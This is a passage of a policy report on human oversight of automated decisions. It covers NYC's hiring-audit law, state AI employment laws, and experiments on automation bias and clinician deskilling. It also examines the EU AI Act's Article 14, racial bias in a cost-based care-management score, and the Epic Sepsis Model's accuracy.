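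The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt give this breakdown in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits itself. They add that the companies came from published lists of employers that had posted an audit. Neither review could therefore detect the more serious violation, which is using a covered tool without posting an audit at all.

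The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

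The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. In September 2026, Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That autumn, the department also warned companies about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes these changes and a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, but its discussion of Local Law 144 mentions no case against an employer. The new division gives the city more capacity to enforce the law, but there is little public evidence so far that the city has used the division to do so.

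### The employer decides whether its tool is covered

More inspectors would not fully solve the problem, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. If an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight in its decisions, a recruiter's rating 30% and experience 30%, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs the recruiter's rating, so the tool is exempt unless the employer also uses it to overrule other conclusions. The software is the same in both cases, and the shortlist may barely change.

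Most applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives the software's output, and the employer may never have written it down. The employer initially decides whether the law covers its tool, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision. Two employers can use identical software and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies.

Ranked lists are especially hard to classify. For applications that nobody opens, the ranking is the only factor, even if the employer says that its recruiters consider many. Using a ranked list this way arguably meets the first of the city's three tests.

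Employers also have a legal reason to decide that a tool is exempt, because they then don't publish its impact ratios. A published ratio of 0.70, for example, could help someone bring a disparate impact claim. New York State amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to recognise such claims expressly, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

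Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. This would make expired audits much easier to spot. But an employer that considered its tool exempt still wouldn't register it, so the city would also need to inspect employers that report having no covered tools.

### Later laws in Illinois, California and Colorado

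Most newer state laws apply even when software has less influence on a decision than New York City's law requires. None of those in the table requires a published annual bias audit.

| Law | How much the software must influence the decision | Main requirements | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | It is the sole basis, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Annual audit, published summary and notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
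| Illinois, HB 3773 | The employer uses AI in a covered decision | No discriminatory effect; notice | In force since January 2026; detailed notice rules postponed |
| California, civil rights rules | It facilitates a human decision | No unlawful discrimination | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | It replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice and a limited right to opt out | Take effect in January 2027 |
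| Colorado, SB 26-189 | It materially influences the decision | Notice, correction of data and human review on request | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects, while New York City only requires employers to measure and report them. Illinois also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. A worker can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights, which may lead to an investigation and damages, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). The department's draft rules would require notice whenever AI is used to "influence or facilitate" a decision, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports. But the state had postponed those rules by mid-June, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026),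 leaving employers with a duty to give notice but no detailed instructions.

California's civil rights rules also apply when a person makes the final decision. They do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool, how well and how recently, and how it responded to the results. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* sets out these provisions. They give employers a reason to test and fix their tools, whereas New York City's requirement to publish audit results encourages employers to claim an exemption. A California employer may still avoid testing for fear of the results, but a court can hold the lack of testing against it.

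California's privacy rules are much narrower. An employer whose recruiters have real influence over decisions may not have to comply, so the rules could have the same problem as New York's law. California has also passed a law that, from July 2027, will require a person to corroborate discipline and dismissal decisions that rely primarily on software, but it doesn't cover hiring.

Colorado's law offers the most direct route to reversing a rejection. If covered software contributes to an adverse decision, the employer must notify the applicant within 30 days. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and request meaningful human review and reconsideration. The state's attorney general has issued draft rules to implement these requirements. The review may still come too late, because an employer can fill a vacancy in less than 30 days.

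## Experiments on the people who review the system or could replace it

Colorado will give rejected applicants a right to human review, and many other rules on automated decisions also assume that a person can notice a mistake and act on it. Two studies from 2025 tested parts of that assumption. In one, people chose job candidates with help from biased software. The other measured how well doctors who had grown used to AI worked without it.

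### Choosing candidates with biased software

For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 Americans online to choose candidates for interview in 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Four of the candidates were men with about equally strong work histories, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and student societies signalled their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and his résumé helped disguise the purpose of the study and identify participants who weren't paying attention.

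Each participant filled four vacancies, the first without recommendations. For the other three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from AI but that the researchers had set in advance. One set was neutral, one was moderately biased, and one was severely biased, recommending only candidates of one race. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers had three language models match résumés to job descriptions and copied the rate at which the models favoured white candidates. For some participants, they reversed the bias, so that the recommendations favoured the other group just as strongly.

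Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white candidates were the majority of those picked for the well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Software favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
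| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly, in both directions. They departed from the software's bias only when it was severe, and even then they followed it about 90% of the time, or about 85% for the poorly paid jobs.

Participants had little chance of spotting the moderate bias, because the candidates were equally good and each participant saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations. Bias of this kind becomes visible only across many decisions, so an employer has to look for it in overall selection rates. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose a clearly weaker candidate if the software recommended one, because it never did.

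The participants were also not recruiters with a real vacancy to fill. The researchers paid them $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. However, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference to their choices. The published figures may overstate how well participants chose, because the researchers excluded the 345 trials, out of 2,300, in which the participant picked the unqualified candidate. The software never recommended that candidate, so those mistakes were the participants' own.

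People with a low opinion of the software seem to have resisted its bias only when it was of a kind they expected. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. When severe bias matched a common stereotype, such as preferring white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants' choices differed by only 4% on average from choices made without recommendations. When the bias contradicted the stereotype, the difference was 49%.

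Wilson and colleagues tried one remedy, an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a racial group with high or low status. Some employers already use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs than those who took it afterwards. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents this as a 13% drop in bias, but Wilson and colleagues report it only as a trend, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

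### Polish doctors on days without AI

Anyone who reviews an automated system, or takes over when an institution withdraws it, needs to be able to do the task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

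At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a randomised trial, the same doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

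The trial randomised the days with and without AI, but it could not randomise the months before and after AI was introduced, and much else changed between those periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increased workload might explain the drop. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

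The detection rate with AI switched on was also lower than expected, at 25.3%. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, which should have put it well above 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unassisted group had already become less careful. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered both the assisted and unassisted rates.

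Most of the decline came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also fell the most, which would be expected if their first three months had been unusually good. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

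If AI did cause the decline, a change of habit is more likely than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Doctors who expect AI help on some days may look less carefully on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in their study.

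### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

In June 2026, a Norwegian trial reported no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

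The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. None of these differences was statistically significant. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Some of these doctors performed few examinations in the final phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the final rate was about the same as the rate before AI.

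Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Both results could therefore be right if doctors become less attentive while AI is available and recover once it is removed. That would be good news for a hospital that wants to withdraw such a system.

The trial is too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. It also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which the Polish measure included if they were adenomas. The less experienced doctors reached the final phase an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed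 by Pedersen and colleagues, which found that unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived.

All of the Polish doctors had learned to work without AI, which gave them a skill to fall back on that future doctors may not have. The little evidence so far is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study covered only six people.

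### When a person adds something

The results from the less experienced Norwegian doctors show that a person can do better with a machine than alone. Their task differed from the one in the résumé experiment in ways that probably mattered. The AI draws a box around a suspected polyp, and the doctor can check that spot within seconds. A laboratory later examines the tissue, so the doctor also learns which judgment was correct. A recruiter who sees that software recommends one of two equally good candidates has nothing comparable to check, and rarely learns how the rejected candidate would have done.

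Even in colonoscopy, the box helps only with growths the AI has found. Doctors have to spot any others without a prompt, and the Polish results raise the possibility that they become worse at this. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review from July 2026, reports no consensus on how best to combine doctors and AI.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A 2020 evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's mistakes. They start from a report about a particular family, so they can compare the score with what the report says.

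Recruiters could record their own choice before they see the software's. Participants in the résumé experiment chose evenly when they had no recommendations, which suggests that this could help, but Wilson and colleagues did not test it. They also gave everyone the same four minutes, so their results cannot show whether more time would have made people more independent. Having recruiters judge every application first would use up most of the time that the software saves. An employer could instead do this for a random sample and measure how much the recommendations change its recruiters' choices.

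### Can requiring a reviewer make things worse?

A rule that requires human review may do harm if it leads an institution to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy papers. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others require that officials be allowed to overrule it, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials must also understand the system and weigh other information. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects.

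People who review automated decisions can both accept wrong results and reject sound ones. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool had recommended releasing, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. People also ignore sound warnings, as a Citigroup trader did before a flash crash in 2022. Explaining how the software reached its result doesn't reliably prevent these errors, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

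Green's second objection is that if an official reviews and signs each decision, the public may blame that official for a bad one, instead of the managers who chose the system or the vendor that built it. Workday's claim that its customers make the decisions also directs attention to the recruiter.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only support sentences judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, a score has to change some of them, and then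 the judge's discretion is a poor safeguard against its errors.

Wilson and colleagues have more confidence in reviewers, despite their own discouraging results. They accept that human review, as employers now practise it, will not stop biased software, but they would still keep people in the process because people are flexible, accountable and capable of moral judgement. They propose testing the software and its users together and training reviewers better.

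Green does not want to remove reviewers either, so this does not directly answer Green's argument. Green would require a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that its reviewers are effective, and to win public approval before using it. Green also argues that the agency should improve or stop using a system that officials would often have to overrule, a condition that Wilson and colleagues do not set.

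Green's condition is worth adopting because an institution can test it by planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. A requirement for public approval is harder to apply to private employers, who don't answer to voters. New York City requires an audit before an employer uses a covered tool, but the audit measures the software's selection rates, not whether recruiters correct them.

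### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on human reviewers for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used in recruitment and credit assessment. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Vendors must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and may leave some of the measures for deployers to carry out. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

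- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The vendor must also enable the people overseeing the system to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. Hiring and lending decisions need no second reviewer, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities.

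The experiments suggest that knowing a system may be wrong does little to stop people from following it. Participants who thought the résumé recommendations were poor still followed them in some conditions, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on vendors does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. Vendors can warn about automation bias in the manual, but they don't control how many applications an employer requires a recruiter to read in an hour.

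The EU has since weakened a related duty on training. Vendors and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the same regulation postponed them six days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

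Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again. But a system put on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In 2030, a private employer could be using a hiring screen that its vendor released in 2027 and has barely changed since, and Article 14 would not apply to it.

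## The care-management score that measured cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. Nurses coordinate their treatment, and clinics reserve extra appointments for them, so that conditions such as diabetes and heart failure are less likely to cause an emergency. The programmes are expensive, so many institutions use an automated screen to decide who gets a place. In 2019, researchers found that one widely used screen gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. Its developer had trained it to predict how much patients would cost, but hospitals were using it to find the patients who most needed help.

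### How the hospital chose patients

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the screen at a large academic hospital. Each year, the software calculated a patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but the developer had left out race.

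At the hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked whether the programme would help. The screen did not refer patients below the 55th percentile.

By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, a figure that covers all such products. The study did not name this tool's developer, but Senator Ron Wyden (2024) later identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

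### Sicker patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Judging by earlier research, the gap in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

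The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A screen used in practice would probably achieve less than the simulation, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic illness in advance, 26.7% of its highest-scoring patients were Black.

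### Spending as a proxy for illness

A developer has to choose a label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. Health data contain no variable called "future health needs", Obermeyer (2024) explained in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, so the developer used future spending as a proxy for those needs. The choice seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more and the programmes aim partly to save money. Spending data are also easy to get and need little cleaning, Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

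But spending also depends on how much care a person manages to get. Suppose Ann and Beth have the same three chronic conditions, equally severe. Ann sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth works shifts, lives far from the clinic and misses many appointments, so her care costs $6,000. A model trained on spending predicts that each woman's care will cost roughly the same next year as it did this year. If the hospital selects everyone above $10,000, Ann gets a nurse and Beth does not, although Beth may need the help more. A model trained to predict how many of their conditions will flare up would give them similar scores.

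In the hospital's data, a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases, but they cannot separate these causes with their data. The same problem can affect poorer and rural patients of any race if they have trouble getting care.

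### Why accuracy tests passed the model

Ann and Beth would each cost about what the model predicted. The real model was similarly accurate. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A test that compared predicted with actual spending would therefore find little sign of racial bias. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so its test relied on the same proxy the developer had used.

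Comparing selection rates, as New York City requires for hiring software, would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The impact ratio for white patients would have been about 0.63, which looks like bias against them. But Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and their higher selection rate was still too low for how ill they were.

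Equalising the rates would have made this worse. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from lung cancer screening. In data from one trial, 74% of Black participants and 62% of white participants had a risk above the recommended threshold, so equal screening rates would have excluded some Black people who stood to benefit.

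The hospital could have found the problem through local validation, by comparing the scores with its own patients' diagnoses and test results. Wyden said the tool came into general use because "there was nobody watching".

### What a different label changes

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

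| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions chose patients who accounted for less total spending than those chosen by the total-cost model, but almost as much avoidable spending. Because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, a hospital would have lost little by switching to this model. The switch would also have nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black.

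### How little the doctors corrected

Doctors who knew their patients might have noticed that some were sicker than their scores suggested. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers estimated that picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

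The enrolled patients also accounted for 3.3% of the hospital's chronic illness, about the same as the 3.4% that choosing patients at random at each score level would have given. Choosing by predicted illness would have given 6.4%. These figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, and other such factors.

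The way the hospital organised the review probably made the bias harder to notice. It referred every patient scoring above the 55th percentile, nearly half of all patients, to a programme that enrolled 1.3%. Doctors considered patients one at a time and had no comparison of Black and white patients with the same score. As in the résumé experiment, the bias was visible only across many cases.

### The developer's repair

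The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients.

The researchers and the developer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same data and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. They did not need to add race to the model or set different thresholds for different groups. Coots and colleagues, who criticize many popular fairness fixes, cite this as evidence that developers can sometimes prevent such bias by choosing the label carefully.

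Counting chronic conditions can also understate illness, because a condition usually enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. Coots and colleagues note that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes may underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care, while one that also uses blood tests can count undiagnosed cases. The 84% reduction therefore may not account for illnesses that no doctor had recorded.

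### What happened after the study

The 84% figure comes from a test, not from hospitals using a new version. In 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the developer to include the improvements in a future release. No public evidence shows whether Optum released a version with the new label or how many customers adopted it.

Cost-based scores remained in use for years. In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today" and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer had worked with federal regulators and state attorneys general and was well placed to know, but did not name any products or say how many were still in use. No later public evidence shows how widely hospitals and insurers use such scores in late 2026.

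The industry's public response was limited. Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American in 2019. Wyden and Senator Cory Booker wrote to major insurers about the findings, and Obermeyer believes the letters had a great impact. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and reported no sign of racial bias. Those models predict risk from diagnoses, and the test did not cover other companies' products.

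Changing the label is easy for future patients because the hospital recalculates the scores every year, but it doesn't make up for the help earlier patients missed. Most of them probably never knew the hospital had considered them, and since they had not applied for anything, they received no refusal to appeal. A hospital that kept its claims data could rescore past years and contact people who should have qualified, but neither the study nor Obermeyer's testimony describes anyone doing so. For some patients, a place in the programme would now come too late to prevent complications.

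### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, the term covers risk assessment and eligibility tools as well as simple formulas. It would therefore probably include a care-management score.

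CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the regulation as it stood in February 2026. It has three parts:

- Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
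- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they identify.

These provisions took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

The duty to look for certain inputs suits a tool like the older kidney function equation, which used race directly, but it is a poor way to find a biased label. A hospital that checked the care-management score for race would have found nothing. It would still have had to identify the score because the score used age and sex, but those inputs would not have revealed the problem with using spending to measure illness. A version without them could fall outside this duty. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital could break it without knowing.

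The rule remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions, which include the one on decision tools, still stand.

Enforcement against a race-neutral proxy is less certain. On 23 July 2026, HHS ended disparate impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the law that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It now acts only against intentional discrimination, though it can still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. A developer that chose spending as the proxy because the data were convenient would be hard to accuse of intending to harm Black patients.

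Private lawsuits cannot fill this gap as they can in employment, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, 2026). The July change applies only to Title VI, and the HHS announcement does not mention Section 1557 or decision tools. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination, so HHS may also interpret it more narrowly.

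In the 2024 testimony, Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes pay for a tool only if its developer states exactly what it predicts and an evaluation on independent data shows that its predictions are accurate, both overall and for protected groups. This check would not depend on proving intent or inspecting the tool's inputs. A developer could still sell a model that predicts cost, but could not describe it as a measure of health needs.

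## The Epic Sepsis Model in American hospitals

Obermeyer's proposal would require developers to state exactly what their models predict. Sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the body's own organs, is difficult to specify this way because doctors and government agencies define it in several ways. Epic, which supplies the market-leading hospital record system, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Independent tests found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported. Epic released a better version in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

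### A new score every 15 minutes

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sepsis is hard to recognise early because its common signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, can resemble those of other conditions. Treatment with antibiotics and fluids works best when it starts quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. At that rate, a 10% risk of death would become about 12% after five hours.

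The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the patient record and scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using information such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

Because the clinician decides what to do, every alert gets some human review. Patients who trigger no alert still see doctors and nurses, who may notice sepsis themselves. This protection is weaker if staff rely on the alerts and watch patients less closely, as may have happened with the Polish endoscopists.

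Hospitals had good reasons to want such a tool. International guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle it. Epic's model also came with software that many hospitals already used.

### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

The best-known test of version 1 covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about seven false alarms for every true case.

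The model caught 843 sepsis cases, but staff had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of those patients. The researchers concluded that the model added little, since those 183 were 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic cited the same 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Both readings are fair, but the hospital would have had to check 38 flagged patients for every one of the 183 it found.

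Epic also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it, and had picked a low threshold. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, but Epic said it suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of cases, and its AUROC would have been the same.

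More fundamentally, Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained version 1 to predict cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill inconsistently, and clinicians miss cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that defining sepsis by billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

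Billing codes, like spending in the care-management score, record what the health system did, which is an unreliable measure of how ill a patient was. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic defended version 1 by citing a study at the University of Colorado's health system, which found it more accurate than the early warning score in use there. A hospital with a poor existing tool could therefore have gained from adopting version 1.

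### A warning that came after the doctors' suspicions

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics, the patient's score could rise, and the model would seem to have predicted a case that the doctor had already spotted.

A later Michigan study tested this on about 77,000 patients by limiting which scores counted. The AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but it fell to 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 using only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. The University of Michigan reports these figures in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’*. Dutta and colleagues cite a lower figure from the same study, 0.47, for scores from before treatment began. The model was therefore close to guessing when a warning would have been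 most useful.

Elsewhere, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. Version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that Version 1 also performed poorly at two county emergency departments.

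One study did suggest that version 1 saved lives. After a hospital introduced alerts based on the model, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified patients from billing codes and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then record 50 more mild cases and all of those patients survive, the rate falls to 13% even though the alerts saved no one.

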